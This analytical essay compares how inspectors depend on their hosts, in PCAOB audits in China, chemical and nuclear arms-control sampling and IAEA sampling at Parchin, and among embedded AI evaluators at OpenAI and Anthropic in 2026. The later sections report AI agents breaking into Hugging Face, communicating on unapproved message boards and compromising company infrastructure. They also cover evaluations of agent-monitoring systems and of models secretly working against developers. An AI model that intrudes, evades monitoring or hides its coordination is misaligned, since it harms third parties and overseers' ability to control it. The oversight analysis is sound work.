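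Both accounts of the interviews could be true. A Chinese official might sit silently while an American asks the questions, or he might help to answer them. Neither account makes clear whether the official may speak, take notes or report to the witness's employer. The PCAOB also gave the CSRC its list of witnesses on 22 August and took their testimony in October and November. Witnesses in any investigation need some notice, but more than five weeks is plenty of time to coach them.

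In the autumn of 2022, over 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms. The board decided in December that it had complete access. The following May, it reported serious deficiencies in all four audits it examined at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. In each of these seven, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

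The high deficiency rate is some evidence that China had not blocked the inspectors from seeing embarrassing material. It doesn't establish that Chinese firms are worse than others, because the PCAOB deliberately chose risky audits and ones that China had previously kept from it. It is also poor evidence that the witnesses spoke freely, because an inspector can notice a missing test by reading the auditor's working papers, whoever sits in on the interviews. She depends much more on witnesses if an auditor knew about a fraud and kept it out of the file.

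American officials have since become less confident about the arrangement. In February 2026 the chair of the SEC, Paul Atkins, told senators that the PCAOB's new members would examine whether its access was robust and look into suspicions that China might be gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, observed inspections in Shanghai and met senior Chinese regulators in Beijing (China Economic Review, 2026, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*).

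A chairman's visit is a poor test of ordinary interviews because everyone involved knows he is coming. The PCAOB could help investors more by publishing the rules for Chinese officials who attend interviews and reporting how many interviews they attended. Investors could then decide how far to discount the testimony.

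## Can samples and measurements be trusted when the host's technicians collect them?

Inspectors who can't rely on witnesses often turn to physical evidence, because the length of a missile and the residue on a factory floor don't depend on whether the staff are afraid of their employer. But arms-control agreements often give part of the measuring and sampling to the inspected country's own people, for the same reasons of safety and secrecy that lead companies to escort visitors.

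### Protecting a sample from the person who collects it

Suppose an inspector suspects that a tank has held a banned chemical, and a plant technician is going to draw a sample from it.

The auditor should choose which tank to sample, because the plant's technician could pick a clean one. She should choose as late as possible, since a plant that knows her choice in advance can flush the tank before she arrives. Even then, she can choose only from the tanks she knows about.

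An auditor who watches the host's technician fill the sample bottle stops him from filling it at a different tank or swapping it for one he prepared earlier. But she may not understand what she sees. He could open a valve on a side pipe that has held only clean solvent for a month, and it might look to her like any other valve.

She then closes the bottle with a numbered seal, which nobody can remove without visibly damaging it. If anyone opens the bottle to dilute or replace the contents, she can tell from the seal, unless the plant can make a convincing copy. She also keeps a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held the bottle and where, from the tank to the laboratory. This makes it harder to swap the whole bottle. But the record depends on the honesty of the people who sign it, and any gap leaves time for a swap.

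Next, she can split the sample and leave a portion with the plant. If the plant thinks her laboratory contaminated its portion or lied about the result, another laboratory can test the portion she left. This protects the plant from a dishonest inspector and stops it from dismissing an honest result as a laboratory error. Splitting doesn't help if the sample came from the wrong pipe, because every portion would be wrong in the same way and the laboratories' results would match, much as the forged documents did at McKesson and Robbins.

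Finally, the inspector needs authenticated equipment, so that she can show it is the approved device and that nobody has altered it. Otherwise, she worries that the host's detector is rigged to give low readings, while the host worries that a detector she brings is secretly recording something else. The two sides might distrust each other's power meters in a data centre in the same way.

Random selection can help guard against rigged equipment. Suppose the plant supplies ten identical detectors, and the inspector picks one at random to use and two to take home and dismantle. The plant's best plan is to rig three, which gives it a 17.5% chance that she uses a rigged detector without finding out, and a 53% chance that she finds one among the two she dismantles. This only works if she can recognise the alteration, and even a perfect detector gives the wrong answer if the technician points it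 at the wrong tank.

Seals, custody records and split samples preserve whatever the technician puts in the bottle, whether or not it is the right sample. To make sure it is, the inspector relies mainly on choosing which tank to sample and watching the technician do it.

### Sampling under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The inspectors who check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention work for an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires representatives of the host country or the plant to take samples when the inspectors ask, with inspectors present. The inspectors may take samples themselves only if the host has agreed in advance.

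The inspectors choose what to inspect, but they must not operate the plant. If they need a pump running or a valve open, they ask the plant's representative, who must comply as far as possible. A US Bureau of Industry and Security bulletin (2006) applies the same restriction to the government officials who host the inspectors. Either group may collect soil, water or wipe samples if the plant agrees.

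The host also takes the photographs. The inspectors decide whether each picture shows what they asked for, and can have it retaken if it doesn't. The annex requires the host to have instant prints available, and each side keeps a copy, so the host has little opportunity to alter a picture afterwards.

The OPCW keeps control of the inspectors' equipment, calibrates and approves it, protects it against alteration, and attaches identifying documents and markings. When the team enters the country, the host may examine the equipment and refuse anything that lacks this identification or doesn't match its description. The host can't otherwise stop the team from bringing approved equipment that the inspection needs.

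After collection, the inspectors take over and divide each sample into eight portions, according to the American bulletin. The host keeps one, both sides hold one jointly, two are for testing on site and four are for outside laboratories. OPCW describes a similar division, but with five portions for outside laboratories and no mention of joint custody. The host may be present for the tests on site. If a sample leaves the site, at least two approved laboratories must test it.

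These rules give the technician little opportunity to tamper with a sample, because he holds it for only a few minutes in front of an inspector who chose it and will take it away. An inspector who is a trained chemist also has a fair chance of noticing if the technician draws the sample from the wrong pipe. The plant has a better chance of hiding evidence by cleaning up beforehand. The OPCW notifies the host before the team arrives, and the host may then take 12 hours to bring the inspectors to the site and up to three more to brief them.

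### Escorts and tape measures under START

START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Inspectors mostly counted and measured things, so a dishonest host would have tried to control what they could see.

START I specified the inspectors' equipment in detail. The list in the State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* allowed each American team five 30-metre measuring tapes and ten 3-metre ones. A tape suits countries that distrust each other, because either side can check it against its own in a few seconds. Heavier equipment went by cargo to sites where monitors were stationed permanently. Under the State Department's *Annex 7 to the Inspection Protocol*, both countries sealed the cargo after packing, and a monitor and an escort examined the seals together when it arrived.

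New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* covered equipment stored in the host country between visits. The host could provide the storage containers, but the inspectors secured them with their own locks and seals, and representatives of both countries had to be present to open them. Neither side could then tamper with a stored device without leaving signs, though the seals could not help detect earlier tampering.

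Escorts controlled much of the inspection under START I. If a cover hid an object, an escort removed as much of the cover as necessary and chose where the inspectors stood to look, according to the State Department's *Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol*. Escorts also chose the points on a missile where the inspectors took measurements, according to the treaty text published by FAS.

The treaty discouraged the host from using this arrangement to obscure the inspectors' view. If the inspectors could see that the object wasn't a missile or anything else the treaty covered, they left it alone. If they couldn't tell, they had the right to examine it further. An escort with nothing to hide therefore had a reason to give them a clear view and get the visit over with.

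Escorts also took photographs at the inspectors' request. A photographer who works for the host can choose a misleading angle, but he can't easily fool an inspector standing next to him. Officials at home who see only the picture are easier to fool.

New START also required the host to put a permanent serial number on every missile and heavy bomber, using its own technology, and to give the other country a list of the numbers. Inspectors could read the numbers during visits and compare them with the list. This made it harder to pass off an extra missile as one already declared. But the host could put the same number on two missiles, and inspectors would catch this only if they came across both. They would also never get to check a missile hidden at an undeclared site.

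These inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limits on the American and Russian arsenals. In November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards new limits (Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026)).

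### The sampling at Parchin

The IAEA suspected that Iran had used a building at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, for experiments related to nuclear weapons. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), information from member countries, including satellite images, indicated that Iran had installed a large cylinder there in 2000 and then put up a building around it. The cylinder matched the design of a chamber that could contain an explosion of up to 70 kg of high explosives. Scientists could use such a chamber to test how explosives compress a dummy bomb core.

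The IAEA first asked to visit the location in February 2012. Satellite images then appeared to show a shroud over the building, new outer walls, a partly replaced roof and large amounts of liquid running out. Iran also demolished five other structures there and scraped the ground over a wide area.

On 14 July 2015, the day Iran reached its nuclear deal with world powers, it agreed a "road-map" with the IAEA to settle questions about its past work by the end of the year. A separate, confidential arrangement covered Parchin. In August, the Associated Press reported that it had seen a draft under which Iranians would collect the samples. Amano (2015), in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin*, said he was "disturbed" by suggestions that the agency had made Iran responsible for inspections. He couldn't rebut them in detail because he was legally obliged to keep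 the arrangement confidential.

Iranian technicians took the samples in September by wiping surfaces to pick up tiny particles. Erdbrink and Sanger's *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA* (2015) reports that the IAEA monitored them with video, still cameras and GPS tracking. Iran's atomic energy spokesman told reporters that the samples were taken "in the absence of IAEA inspectors" (The Jordan Times). The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* likewise reports that inspectors were not physically present, though they directed the sampling.

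On 20 September, a few days after the sampling, Amano and his head of inspections, Tero Varjoranta, went into the building. It was the agency's first visit to the location. They found no chamber or equipment, only signs of recent renovation.

### Were the samples authentic?

The next day, Amano confirmed in *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran* that Iranians had done the wiping, and he vouched for the authenticity of the samples. Varjoranta (2015) explained why the agency trusted them in *Remarks by IAEA Deputy Director General Tero Varjoranta*. He divided the agency's sampling process into twelve elements, including written instructions, the choice of spots, approved kits and seals, training, continuous surveillance, transport and analysis, and said Iran's representatives had taken part in only one. Any break in the chain of custody, he said, would have forced the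 agency to start again. He added that the agency had cooperated in this way with more than 40 countries over the years.

Olli Heinonen, who had earlier held Varjoranta's job, was unconvinced. He knew of no other case in which a country under investigation for possible weapons work had used its own people to collect the environmental samples, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015). He and Varjoranta could both be right, because the 40 countries may have helped mostly with routine checks. A country suspected of trying to build a bomb has much more reason to cheat than one undergoing a routine inspection.

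American legislators had raised similar objections before the sampling. At a Senate hearing in July, Democratic senator Bob Menendez argued that a chain of custody means nothing if the suspect picks and collects the sample. Others in Congress complained that they had to vote on the nuclear deal without reading the confidential arrangement. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank that opposed the deal, later called the sampling rules inadequate and argued that they had made it harder for the agency to return to the site.

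Two other specialists, nuclear policy analyst Mark Hibbs and former IAEA safeguards official Thomas Shea, defended the arrangement in *The Hill* that August, arguing that it did not let Iran inspect itself. Menendez's point is partly wrong if the IAEA's account is accurate, because the agency decided where the technicians wiped. Wiping a surface is also simple enough for a camera to show whether someone used the right cloth in the right place.

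But Varjoranta's count of twelve elements understates Iran's part, because the particles enter the sample during the wiping. If a technician wipes too lightly, or wipes a patch that has been scrubbed, the other eleven elements only preserve a poor sample. Cameras would probably expose a careless wipe, but not a patch cleaned the night before.

An inspector in the room could also have adjusted the sampling based on what she saw. Amano and Varjoranta noticed a floor with an unusual cross-section and a ventilation system that appeared incomplete when they went in. An inspector who noticed these before the sampling might have asked for extra wipes there. The agency could have gained some of this benefit by visiting first and sampling afterwards.

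The arrangement was also secret, so even if the cameras covered everything, outsiders had to take the agency's word for it. The arrangement therefore did little for the appearance of independence. Amano said the IAEA has hundreds of similar confidential arrangements with other countries, which explains why he couldn't publish this one but gave sceptics no more reason to believe him.

### What the samples showed

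Iran told the IAEA that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The agency found no explosive compounds or ingredients in the samples that would indicate such long-term storage. New satellite images also supported earlier signs of a large cylinder at the location in the summer of 2000. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account.

The samples also contained two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. The IAEA considered two particles too few to indicate the use of nuclear material. FDD's *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016) cites a June 2016 *Wall Street Journal* report that American officials thought the particles probably came from past weapons work.

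These results embarrassed Iran, which is some evidence that the technicians didn't doctor the samples. Technicians willing and able to cheat could have added traces of explosives to support their government's story. The uranium particles are weaker evidence, because a technician can't see microscopic particles and so can't easily avoid collecting them.

The absence of explosive residue is weak evidence, however, because a light wipe or the renovation could have produced the same result. It is the agency's best chemical evidence against Iran's story, but it depends on the technicians having wiped properly and on the renovation not having removed all traces of any explosive residue.

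In its final assessment, on 2 December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003 and had continued some activities afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain technical skills and capabilities. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009. Its board closed the investigation on 15 December.

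The conclusion didn't depend heavily on the samples, because it drew on twelve areas of evidence and the building at Parchin belonged to only one of them. The agency also judged that Iran's work at the site since February 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there. The delay of more than three and a half years before sampling probably did more damage than the choice of who took the samples, because an inspector taking them herself in September 2015 would still have been sampling a renovated building.

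### The steps that the inspectors controlled

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | START treaties | Parchin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to examine | Inspectors choose | Inspectors chose the site, and escorts chose viewpoints | The IAEA set the spots |
| Watching | Inspectors, in person | Inspectors, in person | The IAEA, by camera and GPS |
| Collecting or measuring | Host's staff, unless the host agrees otherwise | Inspectors measured, and escorts took photographs | Iranian technicians |
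| Supplying equipment | Inspectors | Inspectors, from an agreed list | The IAEA |
| Judging the result | Inspectors and approved laboratories | Inspectors | The IAEA |

In all three cases, the inspectors controlled their equipment and judged the results. The cases differed most in how much control the inspectors had during collection. A chemical weapons inspector lets the host's technician fill the sample bottle but stands beside him. A START inspector held the tape measure herself, though an escort told her where to put it. At Parchin, the IAEA let the host's staff wipe the surfaces with no inspector in the room, and the host had unusually strong reasons to cheat.

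The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules suggest that the host's technicians can acceptably collect samples if the inspector picks the spot and watches in person. If she has to watch by video, she can recover some of the lost control by naming the spots only once the cameras are running, so nobody can clean them first. The IAEA has not published enough about the Parchin arrangement for outsiders to know whether it did this.

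## What part do developers' staff play when outside evaluators work inside AI companies?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each let outside evaluators work in their offices, using company computers and some of the access that employees have. The evaluators can run many of their own searches, but the company's staff may still decide which records they see, whom they meet and how much they can publish.

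The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and to give them "employee-like access" to internal systems. The two companies have since offered quite different terms.

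### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried a short version of this arrangement. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three researchers study how the agents had behaved. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, who was on contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their investigation.

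OpenAI's staff assisted the researchers by putting together the data. The researchers had planned to spend two days on site at the end of July. In their first report, they raised questions about how the staff had constructed the datasets, so OpenAI invited them back for two days to resolve these. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a fuller set. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages between agents and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, though a small part of the relevant activity was still missing.

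The return visits matter more than the total of six days, because if the researchers had published after the first two days, they would have relied on data they did not yet understand. They could correct this because they told OpenAI what was missing and OpenAI chose to supply it, though nothing in the published terms suggests that they could have required OpenAI to do so.

OpenAI also limited the review's scope to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration between 26 June and 13 July. In a blog post, Greenblatt (2026) lists what this left out. Agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The review also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. Readers could therefore learn a lot about what the agents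 did but very little about whether OpenAI had handled it well.

The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the reading to AI agents. No OpenAI employee did this reading, but the agents probably ran on OpenAI's own models, because the company gave the researchers free credits to use its systems and raised its usual limits on how fast they could use them. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

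Researchers can check AI readers by reading a random sample of transcripts themselves, but they would probably miss rare behaviour. A sample of 30 has only about a 14% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in one transcript in 200. A second reading by another company's model might catch some of the rarer cases, but OpenAI would have to let a competitor's system see the transcripts.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than a hundred word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published one. The researchers paraphrased some of the others. They were free to tell readers if OpenAI had cut something important, and they state at the top of the report that it had not, except where they note otherwise. Without that statement, readers couldn't tell a harmless cut from a serious one.

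OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, they say they worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They write that this worry affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. The researchers are unusually candid about this threat to their independence. They took no fee, but they still need companies to keep inviting them.

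A second project at OpenAI overlapped with this one and had stricter terms. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more openness in future. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

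### Employee-level access at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices. It gave them office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, the chance that a model will pursue aims its developers didn't intend.

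Access to Anthropic's records and staff makes METR less dependent on any one employee. If an engineer gives an implausible account of an experiment, the evaluators can look for the records themselves or ask one of the engineer's colleagues. The evaluators still work on machines and databases that Anthropic's staff maintain, so they could miss records that nobody put into the tools they use.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the evaluators have no access to customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or the internal architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because the evaluators may also work for other AI companies. It says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

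The architecture exception could be important if a model were designed to reason in a form that people can't read, because the design would be both a safety problem and a trade secret. METR might need to know about it to assess the risk, and Anthropic's staff would decide whether the need was great enough.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that the cuts are excessive, as long as it doesn't reveal what was cut. These terms are better for readers than those of the August review at OpenAI, where OpenAI could cut anything that wasn't public.

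Anthropic also keeps the team's material from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with the company on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it makes the team's work harder to check. In an audit firm, a senior colleague can reread the file and notice that a junior accepted a weak explanation. At METR, the only people who can see the underlying evidence are the six who heard the explanation and may have come to like the person who gave it.

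UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only organisation at the top level. The term "independent evaluation" can therefore cover reviews whether or not Anthropic can block their publication.

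Anthropic compares the arrangement to government examiners working inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Krell's firm sells security services, so he may be inclined to favour more of them, but his point about volume is hard to dispute because three researchers at OpenAI had to rely on machines for much of their reading.

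Another difference is that bank examiners have the law behind them, while METR's team is there because Anthropic invited it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. Each has a different job:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
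- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests and look for gaps.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it will give the assessors access to some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible. METR will set its own priorities and design its own searches within the limits agreed for its first assessment.

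Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy than to audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. In the commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the role something like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that might be bought by the company it assesses has an obvious conflict of interest, even if it has turned down an offer.

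Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. The table compares them with the August review and with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | August review at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluators | OpenAI invited METR, which worked with a Redwood researcher | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo |
| Who chooses the interviewees | OpenAI arranged the conversations | Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team | OpenAI selects them, and Apollo can suggest names |
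| Who chooses the data | OpenAI's staff assembled it and added more after the evaluators found gaps | METR searches internal tools, with some categories closed | OpenAI supplies data on agreed claims, models and periods |
| Who runs the queries | The evaluators, with AI agents | METR, on Anthropic's hardware | Apollo, with OpenAI's tools and computing power |
| Who may redact | OpenAI, for anything non-public | Anthropic, in narrow categories | OpenAI, for confidential information, including evidence |
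| Who pays | No fee, but about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI | METR takes no fee for risk assessments | Unclear |
| Who publishes | The evaluators | METR, without prior approval | Apollo, in two reports |

In each case the evaluators run their own queries, so they avoid much of the difficulty that visiting inspectors face in operating the system. The company has more influence over what the evaluators can query and what they can report.

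### What Apollo may publish about conversations with employees

Apollo will have six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may interview. Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee who wants to report a problem without the company knowing would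 therefore have to go elsewhere.

Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

An OpenAI engineer might mention, for example, that his team switched off a monitoring system for a week in June. Apollo can't report this on the engineer's word alone. If the agreed scope covers that system and that month, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to attest to something relevant.

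The rule has some advantages. Employees misremember things, and a casual remark shouldn't become a published finding without a check. An attested statement is also worth more than an anonymous one, because the company has put its name to it and will look bad if it is false. Financial auditors collect similar written statements from a client's management, though under international standards these aren't enough evidence on their own.

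The rule is less helpful to the engineer, because when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm that the monitor was off, OpenAI learns that somebody mentioned it. OpenAI also knows which employees it approved for interviews, so it may be able to guess who. Apollo could make this harder by asking about many facts at once, including some it already knows from the records. But an engineer who understands the process may still keep quiet, for the same reasons that employees hold back when an escort sits beside them.

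Readers also cannot infer much from a single refusal, because OpenAI should refuse to confirm false statements too. Suppose that 80 of every 100 things engineers tell Apollo are true, and that OpenAI confirms half of the true ones and none of the false ones. It then declines to confirm 60 statements, of which 40 are true and 20 are false. Each of those statements has a 67% chance of being true, compared with 80% before Apollo asked. The refusal makes the engineer look slightly less reliable, even though OpenAI did not confirm half of the engineers' true statements.

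Readers would learn more if evaluators reported how many of their requests the developer refused. If Apollo reported that OpenAI had declined 60 of 100 requests, readers would know that a lot was missing, whatever the explanation. A breakdown by reason would be better still, since readers should draw different conclusions from "we have no record of this" and "this is confidential".

OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It can ask Apollo to cut confidential material from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion. It has agreed not to do either merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise, because unfavourable information about an unreleased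 model is usually also confidential.

### What redaction took out of METR's report on Anthropic

A report METR published on 5 November is a good test of how much information redaction keeps from readers. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let METR interview employees. The project was separate from the embedded team's work and began before that team arrived.

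METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive.

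Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of the acceleration. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the company did not reveal exactly what was driving the speedup because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

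McCandlish's second reason is serious, and it applies beyond Anthropic. An audit of a dangerous technology may uncover facts that no responsible auditor would publish. But the company's commercial interest and public safety both favor cutting such facts, so readers can't tell how many of the cuts safety alone would have required. METR has seen the material and could tell them, and at Anthropic the new embedded team has the right to do so.

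Anthropic's staff also supplied most of the information METR used. The benchmark scores came from Anthropic's version of an outside index and covered unreleased models, including three that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Outsiders can't repeat the tests because they can't use the models. METR may well have examined the scores carefully, but readers of the published report have to trust both METR's judgement and Anthropic's data.

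The productivity figure deserves the least weight. Employees are poor judges of how much a tool helps them, and staff at an AI company may be more enthusiastic than most. In an earlier METR survey, 349 technical workers reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and METR warned that even this might be too high (summarised in METR's *Featured Research*). Some of the difference may be real, since Anthropic's staff were using stronger models. But if the company's employees had really produced 12 times as much, its models would probably have improved by more than a factor of 1.9, unless something else limited progress.

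METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. An outside inspector auditing compute might one day have to verify this kind of claim by reconciling chips with workloads. According to Clubic, Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as commercial secrets, so readers probably can't redo METR's reasoning. METR's confidence carries some weight because METR has a reputation to protect and no stake in the answer, but readers who accept the claim are relying on trust in METR rather than on evidence they can examine.

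It is also hard to say which result Anthropic would have wanted. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its research was accelerating, but its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down. McCandlish says METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions, and nothing in the published findings contradicts him. His statement does not address the redactions, which mostly affect what readers can check.

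### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's November agreements fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

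Access to internal messages would be particularly valuable because employees wrote them before anyone knew what an auditor would ask. A manager can prepare an engineer for an interview, but not for a chat he had with a colleague months earlier. Messages also contain many private remarks and unrelated secrets, so a company can reasonably refuse an unlimited search. It could instead let evaluators search by project and date, with a record of any messages it withheld.

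Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI gets to approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Approval can be a reasonable way to keep out someone with ties to a competitor, but it is more worrying if OpenAI uses it to reject a researcher who has criticised the company. Outsiders could tell these cases apart more easily if OpenAI had to give a reason for each rejection and the assessor could publish the number of rejections.

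In October, METR proposed that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

OpenAI has responded to some of these concerns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims. Another spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

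These replies show that the agreements allow more than a list of restrictions suggests. But they don't fully answer the criticism, because an assessor who has to ask for an interview reveals whom she is interested in, and OpenAI can say no. Mowshowitz noted that the partners were credible and that nobody had forced OpenAI to set up the program. He seems right both to have welcomed it and to have thought that it plainly didn't fulfil Altman's pledge.

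Companies have some reason to be cautious about secrets. CNA cites a Reuters report that companies worry that evaluators will take proprietary information to competitors. In its *Updates*, METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to models that were already public, and in the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. These were small incidents, but an organisation that holds secrets from several AI companies is an attractive target. Having evaluators work on company devices, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, addresses much of this risk without restricting whom the evaluators may interview.

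### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the August review.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). He believes he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any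 of the company's intellectual property, and the three fired researchers wrote in an open letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before passing them on (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It also says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. An earlier statement, which Mowshowitz quotes from the *Wall Street Journal* in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accused the three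 of mishandling information "outside established company procedures."

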